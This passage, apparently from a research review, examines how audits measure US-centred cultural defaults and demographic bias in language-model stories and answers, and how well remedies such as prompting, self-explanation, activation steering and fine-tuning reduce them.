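Among the stories with an identifiable country, the American share is 86% for a nurse (120 of 140) and 89% for a Black nurse (168 of 188), so the effect of "Black" shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than 4. Counted this way, the word mainly leads the model to indicate a setting that it would otherwise leave unstated. The stories without an identifiable country may also have been American by default, but their text can't confirm it.

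An auditor can get fewer answers that can't be tied to a place by forcing the model to choose, as Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did. In their study, 3% to 15% of answers still had no identifiable place, depending on the model.

Forcing a choice can also change which country the model picks. The next table shows Wang and Suresh's results for English prompts, counting only the answers that applied a single country's rules:

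| Models made in | US share, free answers | US share, one answer required |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96% | 76% |
| China | 63% | 90% |

The American models look more US-centred than the Chinese ones when they can answer freely, but less so when they are forced to choose an answer. Free answers are a better guide to what users will see, while forced answers show what a model picks when it can't avoid the question.

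### Coding the answers

The easiest way to code stories is to search for country names, but this misses a lot. A search for "United States" won't find a story set in Chicago, and "Georgia" may be a state or a country. The usual alternatives are human coders and a second language model used as a judge.

Audits report these rates of agreement:

- Wang and Suresh's two coders agreed on 83% of 150 answers.
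- For LocQA, people agreed with 92% of the judge's decisions. They checked only 80, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.
- Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found their judge, GPT-4o mini, to be 98% accurate on 264 items. They checked only some of the 24 languages.
- In Le Jeune and colleagues' check of 30 stories, the models matched the human reader in 86.5% of cases. In 8.7%, they answered "unknown" where the reader saw a clue, and the rest were contradictions.

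The rates are not directly comparable, because finding a place name is easier than deciding which country's law an answer applies.

Coders can also agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

where *A* is the share of answers on which the coders agree and *E* is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters most when one code is rare, as with the 7% of Portuguese nurse stories set in the United States. Two coders who each labelled a random 7% of the stories as American would agree on 87% of them. If real coders agreed on 90%, κ would be only 0.23.

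Wang and Suresh's coders reached an agreement of κ = 0.78 with all six codes, but 0.72 when the researchers merged the codes into "one country" and "anything else". These figures imply that about 21 of the 25 disagreements were over whether an answer had settled on one country, rather than which country. Coding instructions therefore need clear examples of where to draw that line.

Wang and Suresh avoided model judges because a judge may share the defaults that the audit is meant to measure. Adding a second judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Mor-Lan and colleagues used two judges, which gave nearly identical US bias scores but agreed less on how often answers used the United States as a point of comparison (a correlation of 0.85).

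Coding errors usually make an effect look smaller. If a judge recognises 90% of the American stories and wrongly labels 5% of the others as American, true shares of 60% and 84% would appear as 56% and 76%. The measured effect would be 20 points instead of 24.

Errors that depend on the identity term are more serious. A judge that associates "Black" with the United States might label stories about Black nurses as American even when they don't indicate a country. The identity term would then appear to change the country in the stories when it doesn't. To prevent this, the auditor can hide the prompt from the judge and replace the identity terms in the stories with a neutral marker before the judge labels them.

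### Choosing a reference distribution

A reference distribution is the set of shares that the auditor would expect without bias. In the example, 60% of the English stories about a nurse take place in the United States. If LocQA's seven English-speaking countries should have equal shares, the expected figure is 14%, so the United States is heavily over-represented. If their shares should be proportional to their populations, the expected figure is about 62%, so the United States is slightly under-represented. If the reference is the world's population, the expected figure is only about 4%.

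LocQA's results show this kind of reversal. Models gave the US answer to 59% of the questions about law and 41% of those about the state and country, so law looks more US-centred by 18 points. The US bias formula subtracts the overlap with local answers, which leaves 5 points for law and 30 for the state and country. By this measure, law looks less US-centred by 25 points, although the models' answers are the same.

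A counting rule can have a similar effect. The title of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' paper describes all language models as obsessed with Japanese culture. Japan was the most common choice in five of the eight models, but only after the researchers excluded countries where the prompt language is official. Those countries account for most answers in seven of the models, while Japan accounts for about 5% of answers across all eight. The result therefore shows which foreign country the models choose most often, rather than their default.

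Van der Linden and colleagues compared the race of fictional workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics for each occupation. US statistics suit their prompts, which all specified the United States. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium, which newer models have since replaced. On average, the models' share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the real share and their share of Black workers was 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. The researchers treat the statistics as a description of the workforce, not as an ideal.

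These four gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero. The official figures can count one person in several groups, so a Hispanic worker may also count as White. The models could also give one person several labels, but did so much less often. Some of the shortage of White workers may therefore come from this difference in labeling rather than from whom the models portrayed.

Averages can also hide stereotypes. If a model made every nurse White and every housekeeper Hispanic, the totals over many occupations might still look realistic. So van der Linden and colleagues also measured the variety within each occupation with Shannon entropy:

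*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is each group's share. With four groups, *H* is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 2 if the groups are equal. The models' workers were less varied than real ones, and nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic.

### Names and racial categories

The models in that audit had to state each worker's ethnicity. Stories often don't mention a character's ethnicity, so researchers estimate it from names, as Shieh and colleagues did using Florida's voter register.

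Giving every character the most likely race for their name overstates the share of the largest group. In Florida, 88% of people called John are White, so 100 characters called John would count as 100 White people instead of 88. Averaging the register's probabilities solves this problem, but only if names and races go together in the model's stories as they do in Florida. If a model wrote about 100 Black nurses and called them all Sarah, averaging would count 75 of them as White. It would also count a character called Maria as 72% Latino even if the story took place in Lisbon.

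An auditor can estimate the error in inferring characters' race from their names by checking how well names predict race in stories that state it. The result may not apply to stories that don't state it, because a model may use different names when it mentions race.

Racial categories also have to fit the country. Van der Linden and colleagues used White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, the groups in their American statistics. Brazil's census has separate categories for *preta* (black) and *parda* (mixed) people, but official statistics often combine the two as *negra*, so *enfermeira negra* may describe more people than "Black nurse" does. "Hispanic" is of little use for describing differences within Brazil.

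Le Jeune and colleagues recorded the world region each character came from instead of using American racial categories. This allows comparisons across ten languages, but it puts Black and white Brazilians in the same group.

### Hidden instructions and settings

Wang and Suresh ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own computers, which rules out hidden instructions from the companies. They reached the other four models through the companies' online services, so those results describe the service as a whole.

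Auditors should turn off memory and web search unless they are testing those features, since OpenAI's older search tool defaults to an American user if the developer gives no location. They should also record the date, the exact model version and all settings. Testing through a chat app is closer to what ordinary users experience, but a company can change the app's hidden instructions during the audit.

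The temperature setting, which controls randomness, also matters. At the very low temperature Wang and Suresh used (0.1), 40 stories from one prompt would be nearly identical. Van der Linden and colleagues used the default settings to see the normal range of answers.

### MAKIEval's four measures

A story can also suggest a culture through its food, clothes or music. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this automatically. The researchers had seven models from 2023 and 2024 write short texts in 13 languages about everyday subjects, such as a person having dinner. Some prompts named a country, some used a first name common in a particular country, and some did neither. Each model wrote 500 texts per prompt.

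GPT-4o mini then listed the dishes, books, songs and other items in each text, and a program looked them up in Wikidata, a public database with one entry for each thing. Each entry has an identification number, names in many languages and often a country of origin, so a dish counts as the same item in Hindi and in Spanish without anyone translating the texts. If a word has several meanings, the program checks each entry's categories. For example, "lemon" can be a fruit or a film, but only the fruit belongs under food.

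The table applies the four measures to an invented example. A model's English texts mention gumbo, jambalaya, feijoada and soup, and its Portuguese texts mention gumbo, feijoada and moqueca.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Share of items that are specific (1) rather than general (0) | English: 3 of 4, or 0.75, because "soup" is general |
| Diversity | Number of different items | English: 4 |
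| Culture specificity | Share of items associated with a given country | English, for the United States: 2 of 4, or 0.5 |
| Culture consensus | Items found in both languages divided by items found in either | 2 of 5, or 0.4 |

Low diversity can reveal a very strong default. In one set of 500 English texts about an American and a book, 499 mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Culture specificity is the closest of the four to the country counts in the nurse example. With no country in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B often mentioned items from a country where people speak the prompt language, but also items from China, Italy and the United States. Naming a country changed the items more than using a typical first name did.

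Average consensus between languages ranged from 0.11 to 0.21, depending on the model. These scores can mislead because consensus depends on how many items each language has. If one language has 10 items and another has 40, the score cannot exceed 0.25, even if all 10 appear in both. Diversity also tends to rise with the number of texts, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of texts.

Auditors also need to check that the model answers in the language of the prompt. In early tests, Mistral often replied in English whatever the prompt language, and Qwen replied in Chinese up to 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues fixed this by instructing the models to answer in the prompt's language.

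Matching the items to Wikidata was the weakest step. In a manual check of four languages, GPT-4o mini found at least 97% of the relevant items, and 86% to 91% of the items it listed were correct. But 26% to 36% of items, depending on the subject, had no match in Wikidata. Zhao and colleagues found that many of these were books, songs or dishes that the models had made up. Others could be real local dishes missing from Wikidata, which would make a model's knowledge of less documented cultures look poorer than it is. Reporting the unmatched share for each country and language would show where this is most likely.

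## What should a model do when the country is left open, and which remedies work?

Two audits from 2026 seem to conflict. Mor-Lan and colleagues count it as US bias when a model answers a question in Indonesian with an American fact, and they treat answers that apply where the language is spoken as correct. Wang and Suresh warn against inferring a user's country from their language at all, because this misleads migrants, international students and others who don't write in the main language of the country whose laws they live under.

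On either view, an American answer to the Indonesian question is hard to defend, since nothing in the question points to the United States. The two views differ over an Indonesian answer that doesn't say it applies to Indonesia. It would count as correct in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test but could mislead an Indonesian working in Malaysia. An answer that began with "In Indonesia" would largely satisfy both views.

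For legal and practical questions, the safest policy is for the model to ask which country the user means or to state which one its answer assumes. Fiction has no single right country, so the goal is variety across many stories. The remedies tested so far mostly change who appears in a story and where it takes place. There is much less evidence that they change what happens to the characters.

### Four policies and who pays for them

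A model that guesses the user's country from the prompt language needs no other information about the user. The guess will usually be right if nearly all speakers of the language live in one country. This approach works badly for Spanish or English, which are spoken in many countries, and its mistakes can harm migrants. Wang and Suresh describe how migrants might contact the wrong agency, follow a procedure that doesn't apply to them or miss a benefit they could claim. Newcomers are the least likely to notice the error, because they know the local system least well. Wang and Suresh infer these harms from the models' answers and did not study users.

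Following the user's location would help the Indonesian in Malaysia. But a VPN can make the location wrong, and people often ask about somewhere else, such as the country they are moving to or the one that pays their pension. The location can also affect answers that have nothing to do with place. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan accept that users often want local answers, but worry that people in different regions could get different portrayals, or a different quality of service, without knowing or agreeing to it.

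Asking the user avoids both kinds of guess but adds a step for everyone. Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions can burden newcomers too, who may not know the terms they need to answer them. Asking also fails when a program sends the prompt and nobody is there to reply.

Answering for several countries avoids a follow-up question, but the answer takes longer to read. The model also has to choose which countries to include. If it always picks the United States, Britain and India, the answer is of no use to someone in Ghana, and people from other smaller or poorer countries are likely to be left out too.

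A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let *q* be the probability that the model's best guess is right, *L* the time that a wrong guess costs the user, and *c* the time it takes to answer a question. Asking is better if

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a model guesses the country correctly for 90% of users, and answering a question about it takes a user half a minute. If wrong tax advice wastes two hours, guessing loses users 12 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If an unwanted setting in a story wastes one minute, because the user has to make a second request, guessing loses users six seconds on average, so the model should write the story without asking. These averages hide how unevenly the lost time is distributed. With the tax question, one user in ten loses two hours while the rest lose nothing.

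Emergencies are an exception, because even a short delay can be dangerous. Listing numbers by country, such as "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico", is better than asking which country the user is in, although Mor-Lan and colleagues' scoring would count 911 towards US bias.

For other questions about institutions, Wang and Suresh recommend that the model use the country the user states, and otherwise ask or briefly warn that the rules vary. If it has to answer before it knows the country, they recommend that it briefly compare a few countries or say at the start which one it has assumed. They have not tested whether this helps users notice when an answer doesn't match their country.

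### Why fiction needs a different policy

Asking the user where to set every story would be tedious, and no setting would make the story more correct. Using a default setting becomes a problem only across many stories. If 1,000 people ask for a story about a nurse and the model always picks the most likely setting, they will all read about the same kind of place.

A model could instead vary the setting from one request to the next. Some readers would prefer somewhere familiar, though, and more stories could get local life wrong. Varying the setting also wouldn't be enough, because a model can include a group often and still portray it narrowly. In *StereoTales*, for example, Latin Americans were the largest group in the English stories, but models tended to portray them as having little education.

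Some remedies for fiction change how often a group or country appears, for example how many characters are Latino or how many stories take place in Norway. Others give characters from the same group more varied lives. A test that counts only names or ethnicities cannot detect that added variety.

### What companies' own rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is general advice about misunderstood tasks, and the example is a user who says "clean up my desktop". In the February 2025 version, stating assumptions and asking questions was only a guideline (the weakest kind of rule in the document), according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi.

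The first version came closer to the subject of law. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) notes that legality may depend on where the developer and the user are. That favours location over language, but it concerns which requests a model may help with, not whose law it should explain.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localisation (adapting a model to a country) may affect the model's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT has to leave something out for legal reasons, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI is testing a version for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods.

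This rule makes sense for contested subjects, since users in two countries should not get opposite accounts of the same war. It is less helpful for tax or emergency numbers, where the correct answer depends on the country, and it doesn't cover cases where the country is unknown. OpenAI's older search tool supplies a US location if the developer gives none, an unstated assumption that a clarifying question would avoid.

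OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since then. The August 2026 update clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* also lists an October update with clearer guidance on memory and personalisation. That guidance could matter here because a saved memory may include the user's country.

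Anthropic has a similar document, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out core objectives for its general-access models. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that specific groups write such constitutions, so the models may reflect those groups' cultural perspectives. The same concern applies to any rule requiring a model to be objective, because cultures differ over what counts as a neutral answer.

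### Naming the country

Users can solve much of the problem by naming the country. This works very well for simple facts, as it did in the 2024 study of holidays and songs.

The effect on creative writing is weaker. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, gave Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, creative-writing prompts with and without the sentence "I am from" and a country. They then compared the model's internal activity for each answer with its typical activity for 22 countries. Without the sentence, 33.1% of the answers were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. With it, those shares fell to 19.8% and 15.5%. The two countries still accounted for 35% of the answers, compared with the 9% expected from an even spread over the 22 countries.

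Some of those answers may have been suitable, because "I am from Thailand" describes the user and doesn't ask for a Thai story. A direct request for a Thai setting would probably have had a stronger effect.

Naming a country in the prompt seems to change the surface details of portrayals more than their variety. Names, food and scenery reliably change, but stories for different nationalities still share many phrases and, in at least one model, much of the plot. Users also have to name the country themselves, which requires knowing that the model would otherwise assume a different one.

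### Telling a model not to stereotype

Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether an added instruction makes stories less stereotyped. They gave 23 models the same 3,555 prompts in three versions. One had no added instruction, another asked for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the third asked for an unbiased story that doesn't spread or rely on stereotypes. The table shows how many associations between traits appeared in at least two models:

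| Added instruction | All associations | Harmful associations | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 | 24% |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 | 25% |
| Don't rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 | 25% |

The request for fairness made no measurable difference. The paper's main text describes the request as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but its actual wording mentions neither diversity nor inclusion, so the effect of asking for inclusive characters remains untested. The wording may have been too vague. When Dimgba and colleagues asked GPT-4 what "unbiased" meant, its definitions included "demographically representative" and "religiously diverse".

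The instruction against stereotypes is the only one that seems to have helped, but the evidence that it reduced harmful associations is weak. Thirty harmful associations disappeared and 17 new ones appeared. McNemar's test compares only these two counts, because associations that stayed the same don't show whether the instruction had an effect. The *p*-value is 0.039, or 0.118 after correcting for three comparisons. The evidence that the instruction reduced associations overall is much stronger, with 148 disappearing and 82 new ones appearing (corrected *p* = 0.00002).

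The harmful share stayed at about a quarter, so the instruction seems to have weakened links between traits in general, not just the harmful ones.

Weaker associations could mean a wider range of portrayals, because a character's religion or income would then predict less about the rest of their life. But the models would produce the same numbers if they described their characters in less detail, leaving fewer traits to connect, and counting associations can't distinguish these explanations. Some associations may also have weakened only slightly and dropped below the threshold for significance.

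### Giving a model its own explanation

Dimgba and colleagues used a method they call BAME (Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation) to balance the gender and ethnicity of characters in stories about 25 fields of work. Newer versions have since replaced all three models they tested.

The method has three steps:

1. The model writes 24 short stories about people in one field, and the researchers count the characters by gender and ethnicity.
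2. The researchers show the model these counts and ask it to explain them. Claude, for example, attributed its many white and Asian managers to Western media and to business stories in its training data.
3. The model writes 24 new stories. The prompt asks for equal shares and tells the model to take its explanation into account.

For comparison, another prompt asked for equal shares without giving an explanation. The next table shows the percentage of fields in which the model wrote about exactly 12 women and 12 men:

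| Model | No request for balance | Equal shares requested | Equal shares requested, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Only Claude did better with the explanation than with a simple request. GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the explanation than with no request, and women outnumbered men in the other 68% of its fields.

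The results for ethnicity were better. Dimgba and colleagues measured the distance from equal shares as

Distance = ½ × Σ |observed share − target share|

which is the proportion of characters who would have to belong to a different group for the shares to match the target. For GPT-4 Turbo, it fell from 23.5% with the original prompt to 20.3% with the explanation. That is an improvement of less than one character in each batch of 24.

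They also looked at combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Latino women, and divided each group's share by its target, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. In Claude's stories, the ratios ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 with the simple request for equal shares and from 0.7 to 1.3 with the explanation. Llama improved about as much, but GPT-4 Turbo's range barely changed.

The explanation may not have caused these gains. The final prompt also included an instruction to balance genders "within each ethnicity", which the comparison prompt lacked, and the ratios measure exactly that balance. A fair test would use the same wording in both prompts and add the explanation to only one.

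A model's explanation also may not describe the real cause of its output. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations only as text that can help to improve a prompt. A model may also be a poor judge of its own output. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models underrated the harm of stereotypes about education, employment and income, which were among the harmful stereotypes they produced most often.

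BAME mainly changes labels, since the prompt asks for equal numbers of each group. It may also change how characters are portrayed. Claude's original stories often described Asian and Pacific Islander characters with words such as "patient" and "explained", while the later ones used "led" and "optimized". But the stories were only one to three sentences long, and the researchers compared the most common words without a statistical test. The more flattering portrayals would also be no more varied if every character now leads and optimises.

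### Steering a model from the inside

Companies, and users of open-weight models, can also change a model's internal activity while it writes. Khanuja and colleagues did this in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, all now old. They first ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through the models and used sparse autoencoders to split the internal activity into features. One feature in Gemma responded to olives and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responded to tea and was active for 18 of the 22 countries.

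The researchers kept the features that revealed most about the country and averaged their activity to get a profile *p* for each one. To steer the model towards a country, they calculated

*d* = *p* for that country − average *p* for the other countries

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the model's activity before steering, *h*′ is its activity afterwards, and *v* is the difference *d* converted from features back into model activity. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a higher value produces more local content but can make the text less fluent.

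Measured with the same profiles, 60% of Gemma's unprompted answers were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom. Every answer is matched to its closest country, even if it contains nothing cultural, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the stories took place there. The list of countries includes none from sub-Saharan Africa and only Mexico from Latin America, while England and Scotland appear separately from the United Kingdom.

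To measure how much a few countries dominated, Khanuja and colleagues used an index that is 0 when all 22 have equal shares:

| Condition (Gemma 2 9B) | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| No country named, no steering | 0.333 |
| Country named | 0.115 |
| Steering only | 0.051 |
| Country named and steering | 0.045 |

The index relies on the same features that steering strengthens, so it may overstate how well steering works. In a more independent test, two other language models compared pairs of texts, and a disagreement between them counted as a tie. Steering alone beat naming the country on faithfulness to the culture in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%. On rare cultural details, it won 53% and lost 17%. Using both together beat naming the country alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rare details.

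The results varied a lot between countries. In 25 faithfulness comparisons per country, steering alone won 19 and lost 3 for Thailand, but won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes needs the country's name to identify the culture before steering can add detail.

Two features of the test favour steering. The competing prompt was only "I am from" and the country, which is weaker than a request for a local story. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest strength at which steering outscored that prompt while the text stayed fluent. Unless they tuned the strength on different prompts from those in the final test, this selection produced some of the wins. The researchers also did not have people from the 22 countries check whether the details were right.

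Steering is the best evidence that a remedy can change more than labels, because it brought out less familiar parts of a culture. But the judges rated rarity one text or pair at a time, so their ratings don't measure variety across texts. If every Thai story featured the same unusual dish, each could still score well. Khanuja and colleagues also warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

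### Training a model to ignore the user's country

Col and Chan tried to remove location leakage, the mention of a user's country in an unrelated answer, by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B further. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training examples paired each of 193 countries with the same location-free answer, so the models should have learned to ignore the country.

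The training had no measurable effect on how often these labels appeared. Llama's leakage rate went from 13.74% to 13.56% (*p* = 0.47) and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88% (*p* = 0.60). The test can't show whether the training changed the range of portrayals, because the researchers searched the answers only for the country's name.

Col and Chan conclude that the bias comes from the models' original training and that light further training can't remove it. They describe Qwen as actively resisting, although its increase of 78 leaks in 96,500 answers could easily be due to chance. One failed attempt with one method is limited evidence for such a general claim. The training may have been too weak, and other examples or settings might work.

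They did not test two simpler remedies. A developer could tell the model to use the user's country only when a request depends on it, or could leave the country out of the prompt until a request does. The second option should nearly eliminate leakage, since the models rarely mentioned the user's country when the prompt didn't contain it. But the stories would again be set wherever the model chooses by default.
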